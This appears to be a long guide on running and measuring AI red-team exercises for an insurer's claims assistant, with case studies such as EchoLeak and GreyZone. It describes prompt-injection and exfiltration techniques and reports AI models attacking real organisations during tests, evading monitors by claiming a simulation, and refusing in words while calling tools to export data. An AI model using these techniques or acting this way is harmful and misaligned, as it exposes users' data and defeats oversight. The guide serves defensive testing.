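Most of these attacks use prompt injection, so the team should test it thoroughly. But the payment check is the better defence against fraud, because all three payment attacks have to pass it and it works without recognising any of them. The team can test it in an afternoon by sending the payment code a few false requests. It protects only payments to firms on the supplier list, though. When a customer names her own plumber, someone at the insurer still has to confirm the account number, preferably by calling a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

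## How is an exercise run, and how are its results measured?

The team has to repeat its attacks on the language model because the model usually chooses each token partly at random, so an email that fails once may work the next time. The insurer's payment code needs only a few test requests, since it treats the same false request the same way every time. The team can run most of the repeated attacks on a copy of the claims assistant with the same settings and a full-sized document store, and save the live application for the runs that need a handler and a supervisor.

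### Why one failed attempt proves little

Suppose a planted repair estimate makes the assistant leak data in 2% of attempts. A team that tries once will probably see nothing. If each attempt has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 2% and k = 50, that is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. With six attempts, the chance of at least one success is 11%. The team should report the figure for the number of attempts its scenario allows.

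By the same reasoning, a run of failures puts an upper bound on the success rate. If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound close to 3/n. The bound is about 6% after 50 failures and 1% after about 300. After a single failure it is exactly 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a public test of this kind. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. The bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind, and Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

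### Where independence fails

Success rates after many attempts are often much lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan benchmark results for that older model. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and over 99% with a hundred.

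This is probably because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 2%. After 50 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have broken about 10% of them, whereas they would have broken about 64% if every scenario had a 2% success rate.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of targets still unbroken after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α is small when many targets are nearly immune. Using 100 attempts per target, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for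 a simpler method.

They also found that the better attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a more elaborate one on the first attempt, but better by the fifteenth. A team that tries each attack only once might therefore drop the one that would work better for an attacker who keeps trying.

Attempts can also affect each other. An attacker who learns from each reply improves his chances, but he has none once security staff block his address. If the application's settings leave little randomness in the model's output, resending the same email mostly repeats the first result, so the team should vary the wording and the other documents in the context.

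Comparisons between attacks are misleading if one attack gets more attempts than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published result in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The first method was scored on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second got only one response. An attack with just a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

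Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success, even though they used no jailbreak. A team that wants to know whether a clever prompt adds anything should compare it with the plain request, repeated the same number of times.

Developers need an attack that works reliably to tell whether a repair made a difference. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all k repeats succeed, which has probability p^k if each repeat succeeds with probability p. An attack that works 80% of the time passes all five of five repeats only 33% of the time. This measure is useful for choosing attacks for automatic tests, but it understates the risk because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

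### Scoring each stage

The team should record how far each attempt gets, since a planted document can fail at the search, the model or a later control. The table gives invented results for the data leak in the insurer's scenario, with 200 attempts on each of two versions of the assistant. Each percentage is a share of the attempts that reached the previous stage.

| Stage | Version A | Version B |
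|---|---|---|
| Retrieved: the search returns the planted estimate | 120 of 200 (60%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Obeyed: the model asks for the marked claims | 30 of 120 (25%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Acted on: the application gives it the marked text | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Data left: a marked string reaches the team's server | 6 of 24 (25%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Alert raised when data left | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

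The attack has an overall success rate of 3% in both versions, but the versions need different repairs. In version A, the model ignores most of the planted instructions, and the browser blocks most of the images that would carry the data out. In version B, almost all the protection comes from the search, which rarely returns the estimate.

An attacker who found a wording that the search always returned would raise his success rate to about 5% against version A and 75% against version B. The 75% figure is based on only eight retrieved passages, so the team should also place the passage directly in the context a few hundred times and report those runs separately.

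In version A, five of the six leaks came with an alert, so security staff had a chance to respond. The team should also record how long each alert took to arrive and whether anyone acted on it, because an alert that staff read the next morning can help them investigate a leak but can't stop it.

Six successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%. If a repair reduced the count from six to two, the difference could easily be chance. Stage scores can also help the team judge a repair. If the repair was meant to make the model ignore planted instructions, the team can compare the earlier 30 cases out of 120 with the new figure, which gives it more data than the six leaks.

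### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

A marked string is either in the server's log or not, so nobody has to interpret the result. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) similarly hid three secrets in a system prompt and had a program search each response for them. The most successful defence was an output filter, ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt. The researchers recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on configurations with this filter.

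That result is weaker than it looks because the filter and the scoring program searched for much the same text. If the model had written a secret backwards or in code, the filter could have missed it and the scoring program could have recorded the attack as a failure. A team should score attacks with a check that can detect leaks the defence misses.

Rules like these don't work for every goal. Deciding whether a reply gives a customer dangerously wrong advice, for example, requires understanding the reply. Many tools judge replies either by pattern matching, which looks for words typical of refusal or compliance, or by using another language model.

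As with membership inference, false alarms can outnumber real successes when these are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives a formula for the share of reported successes that are real:

πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Here π is the true success rate, η is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and φ is the share of failures it wrongly reports as successes. The paper puts pattern matchers at roughly η = 0.9 and φ = 0.3 against modern models. If 20 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, such a matcher will find 18 of them and wrongly report 294 of the 980 failures as successes, so only about 6% of its reported successes will be real. In the paper's test, many of the false alarms were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

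Repeated attempts make a false "success" more likely. If a judge has a false-alarm rate of only 1%, a target that never gives in still has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success in 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that attacks that generate many responses gained some of their apparent success this way. It compared four judge models with 6,642 human labels, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The labelled responses were harder to judge than usual, though, because another automatic judge had already flagged all of them as harmful, so they included few plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

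The choice of judge can change the result more than a repair does. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 responses. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that people had labelled as successes. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the responses on which judges disagree.

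Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested the judges in garak, a widely used scanner for language models. When they replaced garak's mostly rule-based judges with a language model, more than 5% of the verdicts changed in 22 of 25 attack categories, and more than half changed in six. In those 22 categories, the default judges were right 72% of the time and the language model was right 89% of the time, although the default judges did better in four. The reference answers came from a third model, which had agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of a sample of 200.

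Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can make one look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship as

measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge detects, and FPR is its false-alarm rate. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistake on each, so it reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

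Judges may do better when they can see what an agent did as well as what it wrote. In *SynChain* (2026), a judge that read execution logs agreed with people on 96 of 100 runs. A person should still check every reported success and a sample of the reported failures. The team should also use a different judge for the final count from the one that guided the attack, since software that revises prompts to satisfy a judge may exploit that judge's mistakes.

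Grading mistakes affect results most when there are few tests. In *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, the security company NVISO tried to make a practice chatbot use tools that the user had no permission for. The automatic grader reported that the chatbot had passed 93.33% of the tests, but a manual review found one more failure, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. These percentages fit a set of 15 tests, with failures rising from one to two.

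### What happens when the attacker adapts

All these measurements depend on which attacks the team tries. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, showed how much this matters in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. Its staff ran the experiment in AgentDojo, a public test framework with simulated workspace, travel, Slack and banking environments. In each test, an agent comes across an indirect prompt injection while working on an ordinary task.

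The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks fairly well. The strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the workspace tasks, and tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

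The held-out tasks make the result more convincing, because the attackers could not have tailored their wording to them. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model is now old, so neither percentage describes current products. But a company that had run only the public attacks would have underestimated its risk by a factor of seven.

Later studies found the same problem with defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, including special prompts, extra training and filters. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, but they usually came from tests with a fixed list of attacks or a generic automatic attack. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against two defences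 that mark or repeat the trusted part of the prompt, attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to over 95%.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and their automated attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score. The results therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often a fraudster who can send only six emails would do so. According to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), earlier work on image classifiers established that a defence has to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

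A short adaptive test can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Deep and colleagues had a language model revise its attacks over many rounds of ten attacks each. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had failed completely. In longer runs, all five defences that relied on the model or on screening its input failed within 300 rounds when used alone. The attacker usually made little visible progress for a long time and then broke through in a single round, so a lack of early progress doesn't show that a defence will hold.

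The researchers, most of whom work for a company that sells such testing, conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. Their data support a narrower conclusion. With all the defences except the output filter combined, 5,000 attacks extracted only fragments of the prompt and none of the secrets, at least in the exact form the scoring program checked for.

The insurer's team can give its testers a description of each repair and time to work around it. It should develop attacks on one set of requests and claims and measure how well they work on another. Old attacks are still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened a weakness.

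### Severity and the cost to normal use

An average success rate also treats minor and serious actions equally. CAISI measured five harmful tasks, ranging from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with a single attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

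CAISI recommends reporting each task separately. Attacks that ran a malicious script succeeded easily and were very harmful, so they deserved attention first. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often but was still too serious to ignore.

Some tools assign severity automatically. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a system from the security company Dreadnode that combines the type of harm with a score for how fully the target complied. A human reviewer can change the result. But a compliance score doesn't measure damage to a particular business. For the insurer, severity depends on how much money it could lose, how many customers' files an attacker could reach, whether anyone could reverse the action, and whether the supervisor would have a chance to stop it.

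The team also has to measure how much a defence interferes with ordinary use, because an assistant that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Before the exercise, the team can collect several hundred normal requests from handlers and run them with and without each defence. It should count how many requests the assistant completes correctly and how many harmless emails the filter blocks, and measure how much longer the work takes.

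If the insurer receives 2,000 harmless emails a day and a filter wrongly blocks even 1% of them, handlers have to release 20 a day. After a few weeks, they may start approving blocked emails without reading them. Nasr and colleagues found that some successful injections looked so ordinary that a filter could not have caught them without blocking many more harmless texts.

### People and automated tools

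Software can make thousands of attempts while a person tries a few dozen. The table compares some of the main options.

| Tool | What the tester does | What it is suited to |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Writes Python code that combines attack strategies, ways of altering prompts, and scorers | Custom attacks, including long conversations, images and audio |
| garak (NVIDIA) | Runs a scanner from the command line | Quick checks with dozens of ready-made categories |
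| promptfoo | Writes a configuration file that selects types of attack and ways to deliver them | Tests that developers can repeat after each change |
| MITRE's emulation playbooks | Runs prepared automation scripts and chooses the model | Repeating an attack described in ATLAS terms |
| Dreadnode's agent | Describes the goal in ordinary language | Trying many attack methods without writing code |

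MITRE's playbooks are the newest of these and the most closely tied to ATLAS. Their first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with scripts written for Ansible, a common program for automating computer tasks. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported that MITRE planned to publish the code and add plugins for Caldera, its platform for automated attack exercises. A security team that already uses Caldera could then run both ordinary intrusion steps and chatbot attacks from Caldera.

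Dreadnode's agent goes further because it chooses the attacks, writes the code, runs it and grades the results. Dheekonda and colleagues report that this cuts weeks of work to hours. In their example, about 85% of the agent's attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded, but that model had no document store or human approver. The insurer would still have to connect the agent to its mailbox, payment queue and alerts, and a person would have to check the findings, some of which may describe the same weakness.

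Evidence is mixed on whether people or programs attack better. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a study of 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of cases, while for each of those cases, at least one of the more than 500 people in their contest succeeded. This result is stronger evidence for the value of many different attackers than for the value of one skilled tester.

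CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such contests as especially useful for models that resist known attacks. The insurer probably can't invite hundreds of strangers to attack its claims system, but it can have a few people look for new attack routes and wordings, then use software to vary and repeat the attempts that nearly work.

The tools also leave parts of the ATLAS matrix untested. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* describes a preset, a ready-made selection of tests, that covers the 16 tactics but has no direct checks for AI Model Access, which is about how an attacker reaches the model. For Resource Development, the preset tests whether the application will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons. In ATLAS, that tactic covers an attacker's own preparations, such as writing a prompt and practising it on a similar model, so the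 application could refuse all those requests without making the preparations any harder.

The preset also covers only part of reconnaissance. It tries to extract the system prompt, internal policies and details of users' roles from the application, but it doesn't search public sources such as the insurer's job adverts. Prompts alone can't reproduce the supervisor's approval or the wait for a planted estimate to enter the store.

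### Keeping the test contained

An automated attacker can do real damage if it reaches something outside the test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. An outside company had built the tests, in which a model had to find hidden text on a fictional target. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed the systems the models were allowed to attack.

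In one incident, Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and attacked it, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had time to stop it.

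Anthropic reported the first three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search had missed some runs with internet access, and the company found the fourth incident in August. It later searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A team that logs only the final score of each run could not have done these searches.

The incidents show why a sentence in a prompt can't contain a model. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they missed this incident because they treated the model's statements about a simulation as evidence that no real harm was happening.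 Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

A closed network is necessary but may not be sufficient. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment that same month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different failure in a British government test. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

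The insurer's exercise is less dangerous than a hacking test, but the assistant being tested can send emails and request payments. Before the first attack, the team should try to reach an outside address from the test system and confirm that the network blocks the attempt. An automated attacker should be able to reach only the claims mailbox and the team's own server, and all emails from the copy of the assistant should go to a test inbox. The team should also check that no real firm is called Harrow Lane Plumbing. Someone outside the attacking team should watch the network traffic during each run and be able to cut the connection without relying on the attacking software to report a problem.

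## What do these exercises find that testing the model's behaviour does not?

A scenario like the insurer's takes weeks to prepare and needs time from handlers, a supervisor and security staff. The insurer could instead buy a model-behaviour test or a penetration test, which are both cheaper. In a penetration test, security specialists search the organisation's servers, accounts and code for known kinds of fault, such as outdated software or files with the wrong access rights.

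A full scenario can find faults in permissions, retrieval, tools, screens and monitoring that a test of the model's behaviour misses, but a good penetration test would also find some of them. A penetration test is more likely to miss an attack that works through the model's decisions and breaks no access rule. In the Copilot Studio exercise, for example, the agent had permission both to read customer records and to send email. Because a full scenario costs more than either test, it is worth running mainly for findings that neither would produce.

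### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A tester who reads only the model's replies can't see what it does through its tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in six regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. They sent jailbreak prompts asking for protected data and scored the text and the tool calls separately. In one run, the model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols but also called tools to query clinical data and export a document.

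All six models sometimes contradicted themselves in this way. It happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. The researchers had planned about 4,500 jailbreak runs with that prompt, so these cases were a minority, but a tester who read only the replies would have recorded them all as passes.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) sent five open models matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. Command R had the lowest rate, largely because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. The requests with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

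In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), about a third of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

Testers can discover this problem without a full scenario by giving the model simulated tools and recording its calls, which takes little more work than reading its replies. But the result may not hold for an application with its own instructions. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, a system prompt with safety reminders cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

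Tests with simulated tools also can't show whether the real application would carry out a bad request. Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls, which reduced leaks of personal data for all six models even though the models attempted such calls just as often. The insurer's payment check may likewise limit the harm from a model that does badly in a simulated test, but if the payment code accepts anything, even a model that does well may still do damage.

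### EchoLeak, from email to leak

In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, reported a chain of faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could send an employee one email and later receive data from that employee's Copilot session without the employee clicking anything. Ravia (2025) describes the stages in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

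Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but an outsider could get text into its searches by email, as in Zenity's exercise. Microsoft had a classifier meant to keep injected instructions from reaching the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the person receiving the email, with no mention of AI or Copilot.

A search then had to return the email. Aim Labs wrote a long email with many sections, each under a heading on a common office subject such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. If the search split the email into chunks, each chunk could match a different question, so the employee only had to ask Copilot about one of these subjects.

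The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context and put it into a web address. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", because an outsider's text makes the model use data the outsider has no right to see.

The attacker still had to get the data out of the company. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing links in Markdown, a simple formatting language. The same notation worked for images, which a browser loads without a click. The browser accepted images only from a list of approved addresses, most of them Microsoft's. Aim Labs first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, that worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim Labs then found a Teams service at an approved address that would fetch any web page on request.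 The browser contacted this service, which passed the data to the attacker's server.

The email also told Copilot never to refer to it, so the answer didn't cite the message that had caused the leak.

Aim Labs carried out only the full attack. The verdicts in the table are inferences from how each kind of test works.

| Stage | Model-behaviour test | Penetration test | Full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
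| An outsider's email enters the material that Copilot searches | Misses it, because the tester supplies the text | May notice it but accept it as intended | Shows it |
| The classifier lets the instructions through | Misses it if the tester queries the model directly | Probably misses it | Shows it if testers vary the wording |
| The search returns the email | Misses it | Misses it | Shows how often this happens |
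| The model uses the employee's data as the email directs | Can show it with invented documents | Misses it | Shows it |
| The filter lets the alternative notation through | Misses it, because the reply is only text | Can find it by testing the filter | Shows it |
| The Teams service passes on the data | Misses it | Can find it but may rate it as minor | Shows the data arriving outside |
| The answer leaves out the email | Can show that the model obeys | Misses it | Shows what the employee sees |

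Each of the cheaper tests could have found part of the problem. A penetration tester might have reported that the Teams service would fetch any address, but Microsoft could have given the report low priority because an outsider had no obvious way to make Copilot write that address. A model tester might have reported that the model obeyed instructions in emails, but Microsoft already knew about that risk and had a classifier for it.

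Even a team running a full scenario could have missed part of the chain. If it had stopped at the SharePoint route, it would have reported an attack that needed the employee's cooperation. Aim Labs got further by searching through the approved addresses, which is ordinary web-security work. A team of only prompt writers might well have stopped earlier.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything. It found no evidence that anyone had used the attack on a customer. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which draws on public accounts and did not reproduce the attack, reports that Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. Using such an option would stop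 the attack at its first stage, but employees would get less help with email from their organisation's customers.

Aim Labs, which sells protection against this type of attack, describes EchoLeak as the first of its kind. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which had access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Slack AI had the same combination in 2024. The insurer's team can look for this combination on a diagram of the claims assistant before writing any prompts. The diagram will show where a failure of the filters would do serious harm, but not whether they work.

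### Faults that appear only in the whole application

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents 46 attack scenarios built around ten open-source agent applications for work such as email, banking and trading. Four automated red-teaming tools attacked the applications through interfaces that a real attacker could plausibly reach. A separate program then checked the application's records to see whether the harm had happened. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that work on a user's files. It counts an attack as successful only if there is evidence of the effect, so a compliant reply or even an attempted harmful action is not enough.

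Clawith, a platform for office agents and one of the GreyZone applications, shows how an agent can have too much access even if every user's permissions are correct. One agent, Morty, answers ordinary staff in a group chat. Another, Meeseeks, holds a confidential memo about a company takeover. Morty can contact Meeseeks, although ordinary staff can't.

In a case study, the attacking software posed as an ordinary employee and asked Morty for the memo. Morty refused. Three messages later, the attacker quoted a supposed approval from the project lead, and Morty accepted it without checking. The attacker then told Morty to message Meeseeks directly. Morty did so without saying who wanted the information, and posted the highest planned bid, a contact name and the deadline in the group chat.

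A test that stopped at the first reply would have recorded a refusal. A penetration tester who tried to reach Meeseeks from a staff account would have found that the restriction worked. In the main experiment, the attack succeeded in only one of twelve runs of this scenario, so a team that ran the full scenario only once could also miss the fault.

A route by which data can leave an application is hard to recognise when it is also a useful feature. In Slack AI, the route was a clickable link, and in Copilot it was a service that prepares previews of web pages. Microsoft lists images, links and tool calls among the routes that researchers have demonstrated. It also lists a subtler one, in which the attacker can observe whether the application has called a certain tool and learns one bit each time. A team can try each of these routes from inside the application, but it has to test the full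 attack chain to know whether an outsider could use them.

To find out whether an attack persists across sessions, the tester has to look at what the application has stored. In another Clawith scenario, the attacker used the group chat to get false content into the company's knowledge base in 10 of 12 runs. Attempts to poison the stored memory of Letta Code, a coding agent, failed in all 12. Zhou and colleagues restored a clean copy of each application before every run, so these tests show that false content got in but not how it affected later answers. To learn that, the insurer's team would have to ask a new question after the claim had closed.

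The evidence is weakest on actions that people approve without checking. In a GreyZone case study, a banking assistant read an invoice containing an attacker's note, selected the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm. A script simulated the user and ended the conversation there. The researchers scored the attack as a failure because no money had moved.

This was the right score for a completed payment, but the assistant had already chosen the wrong payee, so the customer was the only remaining protection. Microsoft relies on the user's explicit consent when it can't sufficiently detect or block a harmful effect by other means. Only an exercise with a real approver would show how well that consent protects users.

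EchoLeak is also the best example here of a missing warning. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image. Neither they nor Ravia report what security staff could have seen. Microsoft can send a customer's security team alerts from its injection classifier, but an email that gets past that defence also triggers no alert from it. In a full scenario, the team can check whether anything else, such as a log of outgoing traffic, would have revealed the leak.

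### Microsoft's hundred products

The largest published account of such work is from Microsoft's AI red team, which the company set up in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. The team tested models on their own as well as assistants, plugins and other applications built on them. It describes its attacks in terms of ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can.

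Several of the paper's eight lessons are about choosing what to attack. A team should first work out what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read encoded text, for example, doesn't need a test with encoded instructions. The team should then work back from the possible harm to the attacks that could cause it, as the insurer's team did. The paper also reports that simple methods often work as well as attacks that require calculations inside the model. Real attackers usually can't do those calculations because most commercial systems don't give them full access to the model.

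Another lesson is that red teaming differs from running a safety benchmark, which measures kinds of harm that people have already defined. Automation lets a team cover more ground, but people still have to set priorities, judge specialist content and notice how a reply might affect a user. Harms such as bias are common but hard to measure. The last two lessons are that language models worsen old security risks and add new ones, and that nobody will ever finish securing these systems.

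One operation shows why it helps to test the whole system. The team used prompts in a language with little training data to discover internal Python functions. It then planted instructions that made the application generate a script to run those functions. The script ran and sent out users' private data. Testing only the model's behaviour might have shown that the model was easier to manipulate in that language, but it would not have shown that the functions existed or that anything would execute the script.

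Another operation found a serious fault unrelated to AI. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a crafted file that made the server send requests to internal resources. A penetration tester would have had a good chance of finding this, but a team that tested only the AI features would have missed it. Microsoft updated the program and isolated it from the network.

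The video fault is one of the paper's five case studies. The other four are mainly about what models produce, and tests of model behaviour could have found most of the problems they describe. In one, a vision model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image. The team also connected a jailbroken model to speech software to make an automatic scammer, tested how a chatbot responded to distressed users, and checked an image generator for gender bias by producing 50 pictures for each prompt.

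Bullwinkel and colleagues provide good evidence that faults outside the model exist and matter. But they don't count their findings by type, so their experience doesn't show how often testing the whole system finds faults that testing the model alone would miss. Microsoft also chose which cases to publish.

### What model tests do better

Model-behaviour tests are much better for comparisons. If the insurer is choosing between three models, it can send each the same thousand prompts in an afternoon, while three full exercises might take most of a year. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that benchmarks make it easy to compare models on the same data and that red teaming needs far more human effort. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) adds that red-team methods often lack standard scoring and repeatable comparisons. A team may find a dramatic failure without knowing how severe it is or whether the next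 version is better.

Some harms also come entirely from the text a model produces. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to self-harm, the harm doesn't depend on a tool, a permission or an exit route. The user may not be an attacker, so there may be no chain of attack techniques to act out. Testers have to try many realistic conversations and ask relevant experts to judge the replies. A model maker that finds such a fault can repair it once for every application that uses the model.

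The difference in running costs may be shrinking. In *GreyZone*, an attack with Microsoft's tool PyRIT took two minutes on average and used about 12,000 tokens, which costs between half a cent and two cents at the prices Zhou and colleagues quote for a small model. The attacks are also repeatable, because the software restores each application to the same state before each run. The time and cost figures leave out most of the effort, which goes into preparing ten applications and writing a check for every scenario.

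The automated tools also left many scenarios unresolved. Each succeeded in only 21% to 25% of its runs, and together they succeeded at least once in 18 of the 46 scenarios. In the other 28, which included all 14 scenarios for banking, home automation and server management, the applications may have resisted the attacks or the tools may have been too weak. The tools could also make only one injection per run in an indirect attack.

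The insurer could reasonably run model tests whenever its supplier releases a new version, and full scenarios only when the assistant's tools, data sources or permissions change.

### The nearest thing to a controlled comparison

The best evidence would come from running a model-behaviour test, a penetration test and a full scenario on the same application and counting what each one found. No published experiment seems to have done this. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Mind the Gap*, a different paper from the one on tool calls. They attacked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B both alone and inside a test application in which six agents analysed a shop's sales.

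The researchers started with 38 harmful requests that the target model refused when asked directly. They had another model rewrite each request up to four times in response to the target's answers. Against the target model alone, this succeeded on 15 requests.

They then inserted the 15 successful prompts at 29 points in the application's work. On average, the prompts worked 57% of the time as a user's message and 40% of the time as the result of a tool call. Success rates ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the point of attack.

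The researchers also reran the rewriting attack inside the application, using 15 of the 23 requests that had failed against the model alone. It succeeded 46% of the time at points that involved tool calls and 37% of the time at other points. They call the weaknesses this exposed "agentic-only" vulnerabilities, meaning they appear only when the model works as an agent.

The experiment doesn't fully support that label. The researchers didn't repeat the attack on the model alone, where some of the failed requests would probably have succeeded on a second try. The attack inside the application also had five rounds instead of four. Conversely, the 15 successful prompts were selected because they had succeeded, and some might have failed on a second try in the same setting. Prompts that had worked inside the application were 50% to 80% less effective when the researchers reused them at the same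 point, so chance clearly had a large effect.

The experiment also measured only harmful text. It let attackers insert messages wherever they liked, and it did not test access rights, approvers or alerts. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a model behaves differently inside an application, so a safety score for the model alone may be misleading, but it can't show how many more faults a full exercise would find.

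In a fairer test, researchers would plant faults in one application and give three separate teams the same number of working days to find them, each using a different method. The researchers would then count the faults that only one team found. The result would still depend on which faults they planted, so they would need several applications and a mix of faults from real incidents.

### Is AI red teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

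Researchers also disagree about what AI red teaming should cover. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Attackers look for the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of them isn't imitating an attacker. Cyber red teams also have decades of practice, written rules for their exercises and established ways of reporting faults to suppliers. They have already adapted to cloud services and internet-connected devices.

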